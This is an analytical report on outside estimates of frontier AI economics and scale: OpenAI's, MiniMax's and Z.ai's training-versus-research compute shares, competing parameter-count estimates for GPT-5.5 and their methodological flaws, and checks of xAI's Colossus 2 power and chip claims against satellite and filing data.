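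These guesses have little effect on the result. Denain and Wu's 9.6% share for OpenAI is about $480 million out of $5 billion, and GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly four fifths of the $480 million. A different amortisation schedule wouldn't change the share much either. Final runs would be 12% of research and development compute with no amortisation and 6% with a five-year schedule.

The price of a chip-hour matters about as much. Final runs would come to about 7% of research and development compute if OpenAI paid $1.50 throughout, and about 14% if it paid $3.

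In an extreme case, every input for GPT-4.5 would be at the top of its range, and so would the compute of every other model, including five reasoning models and three updates of GPT-4o. At $3 an hour and 40% utilisation, the final runs would then have cost about $1.9 billion, or 39% of the $5 billion. So it seems safe to say that most of the money went elsewhere, provided the $5 billion is roughly right.

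It's less clear where the money went. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* has the heading "Most of OpenAI’s 2024 compute went to experiments". This could be true, since the remaining $4.5 billion is about two thirds of all compute spending. But Epoch AI calculated that sum by subtraction, so it includes small trial runs, generating artificial training data and basic research, and also any full-sized run whose model OpenAI never released. If OpenAI had trained a second GPT-4.5 and discarded it, that run would be counted as research.

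### The lag between spending and release

OpenAI pays for a model's training months before the public sees it, so Epoch AI compared OpenAI's spending in calendar 2024 with models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

Without that one-quarter shift, GPT-4.5 would be excluded, and final training runs would come to about 2% of research and development compute instead of nearly 10%. Including GPT-4.5 is clearly right, because the evidence about its cluster suggests that OpenAI trained it between May and September 2024. Including GPT-4o is less certain. OpenAI released it in May 2024, so some of its training may belong to the 2023 budget, but it cost too little for this to matter.

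Growth in spending causes a smaller error. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's research and development compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, or around 16% a quarter. At that rate, dividing a run's cost by the next quarter's spending would understate its share by about a seventh. By comparison, assigning a run the size of GPT-4.5 to the wrong year changes the share fivefold. The lag can therefore cause the largest errors for a company that does one very large training run every year or two. Averaging over several years would help if the figures existed.

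### MiniMax and Z.ai

In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they had spent on research and development compute. Denain and Wu used these disclosures to check whether OpenAI's pattern held at other companies. They could take each company's total from its own documents instead of press reports, and estimate the final training runs with more confidence because both companies publish most of their models.

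MiniMax spent $141 million between October 2024 and September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million between July 2024 and June 2025. Denain and Wu matched each period with models released one quarter later, as in the OpenAI study. To estimate chip-hours, they divided each model's FLOP by the speed of an H800 and an assumed utilisation. They then priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. The resulting estimates put final runs at 22.6% of MiniMax's spending, or about $32 million, and 12.3% of Z.ai's, or about $27 million.

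The MiniMax figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu point out that this is too low, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research behind them in the total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the research compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%.

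Z.ai's disclosed total covers only fees paid to outside computing services and omits the equipment the company owns and leases. Adding that equipment would lower Z.ai's share. Denain and Wu's article is also inconsistent about utilisation during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. The main text assumes 5–20%, while the appendix gives 1–10%. The middle of the appendix's range makes this training about three times as expensive as the middle of the main text's range.

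Final runs probably took a minority of research and development compute at all three companies. To reach half, MiniMax's final runs would need to have cost 2.2 times the estimate, and Z.ai's four times. MiniMax's estimated share, 22.6%, is the closer of the two to half. If the interval around it is proportionally as wide as the interval for the estimate that excludes Hailuo, its upper end is about 43%.

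The differences between the companies are harder to interpret. A company that is catching up might experiment less, because it can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also behind the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly decline to draw a conclusion from three companies.

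### What later accounts add

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Tom's Hardware reports that it filed for a listing confidentially, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that it has postponed the listing until 2027. But its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 leaked in June 2026. Zitron (2026) published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and wrote that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents.

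The accounts show 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, the same figure Epoch AI had used, and research and development expenses of $7.81 billion, including salaries. American companies generally have to count research costs in the year they incur them, so the $7.81 billion should be a ceiling on research and development compute. This rules out a five-year amortisation schedule, which would imply $8 billion for compute and so exceed that total even without salaries. A four-year schedule would leave only $0.8 billion for everything else, which is hard to believe. A two-year schedule would imply $5 billion, well below the ceiling.

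Zitron doesn't say how much of the 2024 research expenses went to compute, but he gives a partial figure for 2025. Of the $19.18 billion in research expenses that year, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and he believes this was mostly for training models. If the same 55% applied in 2024, research and development compute would have been $4.3 billion. The share spent on compute in 2025 was probably higher than 55%, because OpenAI had by then begun to rent from other companies too. The $10.59 billion also exceeds the $9 billion projected for 2025, which is a reason not to put much weight on projections in investor documents.

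The inference figure is less reliable. The investor documents listed $1.8 billion for 2024, while the accounts show a cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving paying customers) of $2.65 billion. Some of the difference may be Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. An earlier leak, described in The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, put inference at $3.77 billion, more than the whole cost of revenue. If that figure is correct, part of it must be recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) had to revise their estimates in *Can AI companies become profitable?* because their figure for sales and marketing had included the cost of running models for free users. If inference took $3.77 billion of the $6.8 billion total, $3 billion would remain for research and development, and final training runs would account for 16%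 of that.

The dollar amounts may not reflect market prices either. Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft* cites a source who claims that OpenAI paid for most of its training with credits it received as part of Microsoft's investment. Two companies have less reason to agree on market prices when they settle a bill in credits.

Anthropic's disclosures come from an official filing, a registration statement that the American regulator declared effective on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. After allowing for free users, it estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

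Published accounts also make it easier to catch mistakes in the press. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports "an additional US$5 billion" for the same quarter and adds that revenue per dollar of compute fell. The $5 billion can't be the quarter's total, because third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion and the ratio would have risen from $2.08 in the second quarter to $3.39. With spending of $10 billion, it falls to $1.70.

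Outsiders can't use the prospectus to repeat the OpenAI calculation, however, because it doesn't separate training from research. Applying the shares found at the other three companies to the $5.93 billion would give between $570 million and $1.3 billion for final runs in six months. That range is probably too high, because the $5.93 billion includes staff using Claude for their daily work. Outsiders could estimate both the total and the runs for MiniMax and Z.ai because those companies published models as well as accounts. Anthropic's models are closed, so outsiders have only the total from its accounts.

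## GPT-5.5's parameter count: estimates from outside the company

Analysts can't work out how many parameters an OpenAI model has just from the company's spending and the number of chips it rents. xAI has published parameter counts for models it is training, but OpenAI has published none for GPT-5.5, one of its leading models in the spring of 2026. Analysts have tried to estimate model sizes from answers to questions, response times and prices, all of which outsiders can observe. The two best-known estimates for GPT-5.5 are 9.7 trillion and 1.5 trillion parameters, and both came from largely the same set of answers.

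### Estimating size from obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it can't work out the year in which a provincial museum opened. It has to have stored the year during training, which takes up space. If the plausible years run from 1500 to 2025, picking out the right one takes about 9 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Earlier experiments that Li cites found that models store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. This gives a lower bound:

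parameters ≥ bits of stored facts / bits per parameter

A model that has memorized a billion such years therefore needs at least 2.5 billion parameters, however well its developer trained it. It may have many more, because it also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning and may store facts that nobody asks about.

Taken literally, the bound is far too weak to be useful here, because the answers to all 1,400 questions in Li's test, at 9 bits each, would fit into about 3,500 parameters. Li reaches estimates in the trillions statistically, by treating the questions as a sample of everything a model knows and comparing the scores of closed models with those of open-weight models whose size is public.

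He sorted the questions by obscurity into seven tiers of 200, using six reference models of increasing ability. The easiest tier holds questions that a model with half a billion parameters could answer, such as the capital of Norway. The hardest holds questions that all six models got wrong, such as where a minor river in northern Russia ends. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a model gained a point for a correct answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and got nothing for saying it didn't know. Its accuracy was the average of its seven tier scores.

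Li then fitted a straight line to the results of 89 open-weight models:

accuracy = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

N is the number of parameters in billions, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 15 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, he measured its accuracy and solved for N:

N = 10^((accuracy − 0.132) / 0.147)

He estimates that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 29 trillion, based on an accuracy of about 72%. One more percentage point of accuracy would raise the estimate by 17%.

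There is good reason to expect a line of this kind, because a few facts appear on the web very often and a great many appear rarely, and a larger model knows more of the rare ones. The line also fitted well, with an R² (the share of the variation in accuracy that it accounts for) of 0.917. When Li removed one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.6.

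Newer models also don't seem to store more facts per parameter, which would have made estimates of their size too high. In a later analysis of 100 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026, Li found that accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The re-analysis and Li's reply

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan checked the paper soon after it appeared, using Li's published code and data. They found that the code did not score the models as the paper described. According to the paper, a model with enough wrong answers could score below zero in a tier, but the code replaced every negative tier score with zero.

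This floor mostly helps small models. Suppose a small model guesses at nearly everything and, in each of the three hardest tiers, gets 5% of the questions right and 60% wrong. It scores −55% in each of those tiers, or zero with the floor, so the floor raises its overall accuracy by about 24 points. A large model that admits when it doesn't know has few negative scores to remove and gains little. Raising the small models makes the line flatter, and on a flatter line the same lead in accuracy corresponds to a much larger lead in size. Removing the floor cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion when the model answered without reasoning first. (Li's headline figure of 9.7 trillion was for GPT-5.5 with reasoning.)

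Sturgeon and Chan also identified 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. About a quarter of the questions about computer scientists concerned someone who shared a name with another published researcher. Newer surveys had overturned the listed answer to a question about the highest peak in Bangladesh. Removing the 131 questions and the floor gave an estimate for GPT-5.5 of about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

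They took the size of the drop as evidence that the method depends too heavily on scoring choices. They did not claim that 1.5 trillion was right, and said they were quite unsure how large GPT-5.5 is. The intervals support their concern about scoring, since Li's original interval excludes 1.5 trillion and the corrected one excludes 9.7 trillion. Each interval accounts for the scatter of models around its own line, but not for how another scoring rule could change that line.

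Li largely agreed. He replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He also recalculated GPT-5.5's size under a range of settings, in trillions of parameters, with R² in brackets:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Line fitted to all 89 open-weight models | Line fitted to the 37 mixture-of-experts models |
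|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Makes no difference | 7.6 (0.908) | 10.4 (0.673) |
| Half a point | Yes | 8.3 (0.920) | 8.4 (0.777) |
| Half a point | No | 3.1 (0.878) | 4.2 (0.826) |
| One point | Yes | 8.8 (0.917) | 7.8 (0.792) |
| One point | No | 1.9 (0.784) | 2.6 (0.802) |

The estimates run from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, although the model gave the same answers throughout.

### Why a good fit did not protect the estimate

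Li explained that he had chosen his settings to get the highest R² on open-weight models, but his own table shows that the best setting depends on which models are included. The fit is better with the floor for all 89 models, but better without it for the mixture-of-experts models alone, which are probably more like GPT-5.5. The best fit gives an estimate of 8.3 trillion parameters in one case and 4.2 trillion in the other.

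The wide range of model sizes also inflates R². The smallest model in the calibration has 135 million parameters and the largest has 1.6 trillion, so even a crude test would separate most of them by size. For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in his revised paper, Li reports an R² of only 0.67. Combining the two types of model also makes the slope steeper. Accuracy rises by 15.1 points per tenfold increase in size among dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and by 14.5 points among mixture-of-experts models, but by 15.9 points when Li combines them, because mixture-of-experts models tend to be larger and also score slightly higher for their size.

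Removing one model at a time doesn't test extrapolation, because the calibration usually still includes both larger and smaller models. Li's line has only two calibration points above a trillion parameters, and none near five or ten trillion. A stricter test would remove all of the largest models and predict their sizes from the rest. The original line was already inaccurate near the top of its range, where it estimated that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, had 3.1 trillion. Kimi was one of the six reference models used to sort the questions, which raised its score, so this error somewhat exaggerates how inaccurate the line is there.

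The line may also stop being straight. In Li's account, accuracy within each tier follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply over some range of sizes and then levelling off. Averaging the seven curves gives a nearly straight line as long as one tier starts to rise when another levels off. Above the largest open-weight models, whether the line stays straight depends on how accuracy in the two hardest tiers changes with size, and the open-weight models provide little evidence about that.

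Finally, closed models may differ from the open-weight models in ways that affect the score. Li left out some open-weight models because they refused too many questions or because post-training had damaged their recall. An analyst can see when an open-weight model's score is badly out of line with its size, but can't check this for a closed model because its size is undisclosed. Some estimates were far off even for the models Li kept. He reports estimates of 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

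### The revised estimate

Li's revised paper uses 93 open-weight models and drops 89 doubtful questions. It no longer penalizes wrong answers, so scores can't be negative and the floor makes no difference. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 on either side of the central value, and Li now presents the results mainly as ranges. The range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, with a central value of 4.7 trillion. The range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.5 to 5.1 trillion, with a central value of 1.6 trillion, down from 5.3 trillion in the first version.

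This result is much more cautious, but the estimate still isn't stable. Li had estimated 7.6 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 in his reply, using the same scoring rule. He writes that dropping the doubtful questions changed the estimates for leading closed models by less than 5%, so most of the fall to 4.7 trillion must have come from something else, perhaps the changed set of calibration models.

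Ending the penalty also introduces its own bias, because a model that declines to answer now gets the same score as one that guesses wrongly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The revised formula converts those scores to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, but Anthropic is very unlikely to have made the successor over twenty times smaller. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, whereas 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Similarly, the formula gives Claude Opus 4.8 236 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the figure for Opus 4.6 when both answer without reasoning first. Li therefore treats his estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

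Models that guess benefit from the same rule. GPT-4.1 almost never admitted ignorance on the harder questions it failed to answer correctly. Its estimated size is 2.2 trillion parameters without a penalty and 1.2 trillion with a one-point penalty and the floor.

A comparison with the largest open-weight model may be more reliable than any point on the line. In the sixth tier, GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 46% correctly when it reasoned first and 16.5% when it didn't. GPT-5.5 therefore probably has more than 1.6 trillion parameters, unless OpenAI's training data covered these facts much better or DeepSeek's post-training suppressed them. This comparison doesn't depend on the line, but it gives no upper limit.

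### Lower bounds from memorised texts

Some of these problems disappear if the test has no questions that a model might refuse and no penalty that the researcher must choose. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models fragments of 37 well-known texts, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the American constitution, and asked for the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so he assumed that differences in recall would mostly reflect differences in size. The models largely agreed on which of the texts were easiest to continue, which fits this assumption fairly well. They agreed much less about four obscure texts.

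The fragments came in six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens. For each text and length, Nikolić recorded how often a model was right, and also how much better it did than on the obscure texts. This gave 444 numbers per model. He reduced them to a single score, using the weighted combination that varied most from model to model, and fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models:

parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62 × score)

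When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, all 19 estimates were within a factor of two. He also developed a statistical test for which of two models is larger, based on whether one consistently recalls more than the other across the texts. About nine in ten of its positive results were correct.

Both methods work less well for mixture-of-experts models. Nikolić therefore gives only a lower bound for them, which is the larger of half the size estimated from the curve and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats. When he tested this on 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true size, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of that size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the bound was 111 billion.

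The curve put WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, at 302 billion, and only halving that estimate brought the bound below the true figure. The curve overestimated the model's size even though Nikolić argues that it shouldn't, on the grounds that a mixture-of-experts model can't recall more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. All sixteen bounds were correct, which is encouraging, but a method that failed one time in six would still get all sixteen right about 5% of the time.

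Nikolić did not test GPT-5.5, but he tested Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated that it has at least 433 billion parameters. Li's first estimate for the model was 5.3 trillion, about twelve times as high. The two figures are compatible because Nikolić's is a lower bound, but if Li's were right, that bound would be only 8% of the true size, looser than for any of the 16 models Nikolić could check. If the bound's tightness for Opus 4.6 is within the range seen for those models, the model has between 0.5 and 3.9 trillion parameters. This is some evidence against Li's first estimate and fits well with his revised range of 0.5 to 5.1 trillion.

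The two methods disagree on Claude Sonnet 4 if the revised formula's result is taken as an estimate. The formula gives 49 billion parameters, and the top of a 90% interval would be about 157 billion, but Nikolić finds that Sonnet 4 recalls the texts better than a dense model with 405 billion. His bound is more believable because a model is unlikely to refuse to continue *Alice in Wonderland*, while Li's interval doesn't allow for a model refusing questions it could answer.

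Nikolić draws a stronger conclusion from his bounds than they can support. He suggests that OpenAI may have stopped enlarging its models and improved them in other ways, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a lower bound of 111 billion parameters. But 111 billion is the size of one of the dense models he used for comparison, and the next two sizes up are 124 billion and 405 billion. Several open-weight models with between 397 billion and a trillion parameters have the same bound, so OpenAI could have more than doubled the size of its models between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without changing this result.

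### Speed, timing and price

Speed provides evidence about a different quantity, the number of active parameters. As in Patel and Wong's argument about GPT-4's design, what limits the reply to one user is how fast a server can read those parameters from memory:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Suppose a server can read 20 trillion bytes per second, stores each parameter in one byte, and replies at 100 tokens per second. Then the model can have at most 200 billion active parameters. If the server stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit is 400 billion, and if the company spreads the model over twice as many chips, the limit could double again. This reasoning works better for ruling out a very large dense model than for estimating a model's size, because outsiders usually don't know the hardware or the number format. Li puts the uncertainty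 of estimates from speed and price at a factor of two or more.

Careful timing can reduce the guesswork, but so far researchers have shown this only for small models. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the parameter counts of open models above 3 billion parameters. Their average error was about 53% when they already knew the model's hidden dimension (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it) and about 65% when they had to estimate that too. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the lower well-known estimate for GPT-5.5. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the timing estimates on deployed mixture-of-experts models or in varied serving conditions, both of which an analyst would face with a leading closed model.

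List prices are easier to find than response times but are weaker evidence of size. A larger model costs more to run, so an analyst can subtract an assumed profit from the price and estimate the model's size from the remaining cost. But if the analyst assumes that half the price is profit and the true share is 80%, the estimated cost is 2.5 times the true cost, and the estimated size is too high by about the same factor.

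Open-weight models let us check how closely price tracks size. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Haorui Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied companies that sell access to such models. (Bojie Li, who wrote about obscure facts, is a different researcher.) They found that price was not a simple function of total parameters, and that models with similar numbers of active parameters could have different prices. Most sellers of popular models charged within 5% of the developer's price, even though the same model's speed varied a lot between sellers. Sellers seem to copy the developer's price rather than calculate one from their costs.

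Speed has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2's average speed was about 90% higher through selected sellers than through DeepSeek's own service. An analyst who inferred size from speed alone would get two estimates for the same model that differ by nearly a factor of two. Several of the researchers work for the company whose service collected the data and chose the sellers, so they have an interest in showing that the choice matters. This is less of a concern for their finding about prices, which come from public lists.

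If price is a poor guide to size for open-weight models, it is probably a worse one for GPT-5.5. Competition between sellers should push the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of running it. The developer of a closed model like GPT-5.5 controls access to it and so has more freedom to set the price.

### Total and active parameters

Combining the methods, as Bojie Li suggests, could improve these estimates, but one difficulty is that they measure different things. Knowledge of obscure facts seems to depend on total parameters, because any expert in a mixture-of-experts model can store a fact. Speed and the computing part of the cost depend more on active parameters. A model with 2 trillion total parameters and one with 8 trillion might reply at the same speed if both had 150 billion active. So a speed estimate narrows the range for total parameters only if the analyst knows roughly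 what fraction of them is active.

The evidence that a model's factual knowledge depends on its total parameters is reasonable but weaker than it first appears. Among mixture-of-experts models, Li reports an R² of 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active ones. But most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R² even when predictions are fairly good. Sturgeon and Chan pointed out that the typical error in estimating a model's size, in the first version of Li's paper, was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones, a much smaller difference than the one in R².

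### What a correct count would tell about capability

If OpenAI disclosed GPT-5.5's total parameter count, outsiders could estimate the minimum hardware needed to store one copy of the model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters needs at least 19 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a model with 9.7 trillion needs at least 122. OpenAI would need more memory to serve users.

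Training compute can't be calculated from the total parameter count alone. Suppose GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion total parameters and OpenAI trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. If the share of active parameters were the same as in V4-Pro, about 3%, training would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5.5 were dense, with all its parameters active, training would have taken about 9.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over thirty times as much.

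The parameter count would also be a weak guide to how well the model reasons. Li found that size explained about half the variation in scores among 30 open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 90% for his own questions. GPQA Diamond scores for models of a given size also rose by about two points a month. An analyst would therefore also need to know when a model was trained, and even then could only roughly estimate its score.

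The way a company runs a model also affects its score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 14.6 points higher on Li's test when it reasoned before answering than when it answered directly. On his line, that gain is equivalent to about eight times as many parameters.

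## xAI's list of seven models in training: power, counts and sizes against what was released

On 8 April 2026 Elon Musk, who founded xAI and runs SpaceX, posted on X that the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis had seven models in training. They were Imagine V2 (which makes images and video), two variants with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion. He added, "Some catching up to do." The date comes from Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* and the wording from a copy in Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2*.

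The Russian site vc.ru printed 4.6 trillion instead of 6 trillion in *Илон Маск заявил, что xAI обучает модель на 10 трлн параметров*. This is almost certainly a slip, since the same article mentions that Musk promised in November 2025 that Grok 5, xAI's next major model, would have 6 trillion parameters.

Outsiders can test the total power behind xAI's list against Musk's claims about Colossus 2, and the list itself against what xAI later said and released.

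### Musk's gigawatt

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows his companies. The same week, Epoch AI published a satellite image suggesting the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

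Musk didn't say what his gigawatt figure included. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates IT power, which is the power that the chips, servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling. If he meant the whole site, his figure should be compared with a larger number, so the last column below multiplies IT power by 1.4, the ratio Epoch AI uses for most companies' sites.

| Date | Musk's claim | IT power, Epoch AI | Whole site at 1.4 times IT power |
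|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1,000 MW | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| April 2026 | 1,500 MW | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| June 2026 | | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | | 1,531 MW | 2,143 MW |

Neither claim holds, whether power is measured as IT power or as total site power. In January the site had about a quarter of a gigawatt of IT power and about a third of a gigawatt in total. Total power probably passed one gigawatt between April and June. Epoch AI expects IT power to reach 1.5 gigawatts about ten months after Musk's date.

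SpaceX's own figures also contradict the January claim. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and filed for a share sale in May. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports a company-wide "nameplate compute draw" of 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and 1 gigawatt at the end of March 2026. SpaceX states that Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power", so in March the two sites together had the power Musk had claimed for one of them in January. The filing still describes SpaceX as the first to deploy a gigawatt-scale training cluster, which fits the March figure only if the two sites count as one cluster.

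Similarly, the press apparently reported a planned chip count as the number installed. vc.ru wrote that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips in July 2025, and Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* reported about the same number in use in January 2026. But the first cluster at the site, which Epoch AI dates to October 2025, had 110,000. Musk gave 550,000 as the number in operation in September 2026, fourteen months after vc.ru's date.

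### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a chip that can't get rid of its heat has to slow down or stop. The cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. An analyst can estimate the most IT power the site can run by counting the cooling units, identifying their type, and multiplying the count by the heat each can remove.

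SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, did this at Colossus 2 in August 2025. It counted 119 chillers in photographs and estimated that they provided about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from early September and also estimated 200 megawatts. Eight months later, SpaceX disclosed in its filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of compute power, so both power estimates were about 5% too low.

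Cooling is an imperfect measure. The same fans remove more heat in cold weather, so a limit calculated for a Memphis summer is too low in January. That might explain a gap of tens of percent, but hardly a threefold one. Cooling capacity also limits how much a site can run but doesn't show that the chips are there, since an operator might install the coolers months before the servers arrive.

Power equipment provides a second estimate, and permits help to identify the equipment. Many of Colossus 2's gas turbines stand across the state border in Mississippi, so an analyst who looked only at Memphis would miss them. But permits can understate how much equipment is installed. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, notes that xAI had a permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1 when aerial photographs showed 35. Installed capacity can also overstate usable power. ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить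 в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* summarises an analysis that counted 89 turbines at Colossus 2, able to generate about 2.5 gigawatts, of which environmental rules would let the company use only 1.24.

Different estimates of Colossus 1's IT power agree closely. Cleanview adds 300 megawatts from the grid to 198 from the twelve remaining turbines and gets about 500 for the whole site. Dividing by 1.4 gives about 356 megawatts of IT power. By Musk's count, the site has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. At 1,450 watts for each H100 or H200 and about 2,170 for each GB200, they would draw 355 megawatts. Epoch AI's figure is about 344, if one subtracts its 946 for Colossus 2 from the 1.29 gigawatts that *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites for both sites together.

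The 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 seems to come mostly from SpaceX's filing rather than from satellite measurement. According to the filing, the first cluster has 210 megawatts of compute power and the second 220, and the next phase would add over 400. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers alone. Counting the next phase as 400, the total is 830 megawatts, and 946 is 1.14 times that. Epoch AI's earlier estimates of 239 and 490 megawatts are also 1.14 times the filing's figures for the first cluster and for the first two combined, so it has presumably added a fixed 14% for network and other equipment.

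The outside evidence for June comes from Epoch AI, which calculated that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. These estimates are 10% and 5% below the 946 megawatts SpaceX declared, well within the usual error of 1.4x. The satellite evidence therefore supports SpaceX's declaration and could easily have exposed a claim of two gigawatts, but it isn't precise enough to replace the declared figure.

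Getting from power to computing speed takes two more steps, and the type of chip matters more than the wattage. Suppose an analyst had only the 850 megawatts from the cooling:

| Assumed chip | IT power per chip | Chips | Peak 8-bit FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2,170 W | 392,000 | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| H100 | 1,450 W | 586,000 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Declared: GB200 and GB300 | 2,150 W | 440,000 | 2.2 × 10²¹ |

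An analyst who assumed the right chip would underestimate by about 11%. Assuming the wrong chip would make the estimate 47% too low, even though the analyst would count a third more chips than the site had. Photographs of a building's roof don't show which chips are inside. *Largest AI Data Center*, a note on Epoch AI's data, explains that the estimates for most sites assume the best-selling chips, and that the Colossus estimates are more certain because the company disclosed its chip types and counts.

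### Errors of date

An estimate for a site growing this fast can be accurate on the day of the photograph and badly wrong a few months later. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 nearly doubled between 6 April and 15 June. Epoch AI's page for the site, updated in August, lists only five high-resolution images, the latest from 23 June.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts but now ranks it second, behind Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. SpaceX's reported company-wide capacity grew over the same months, from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June (The Decoder, *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*) to 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand*, 2026).

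Musk's September chip count supports the same conclusion. In Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, he puts 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s at Colossus 2, which is 110,000 more chips than Epoch AI's estimate implies. The extra chips would draw about 250 megawatts, close to the 0.3 gigawatts by which the company's total rose. If they are at Colossus 2, its IT power in September was about 1.2 gigawatts and the 946-megawatt figure is out of date. But Musk and SpaceX are hardly independent sources, and Musk's record at this site is a reason to wait for a new image.

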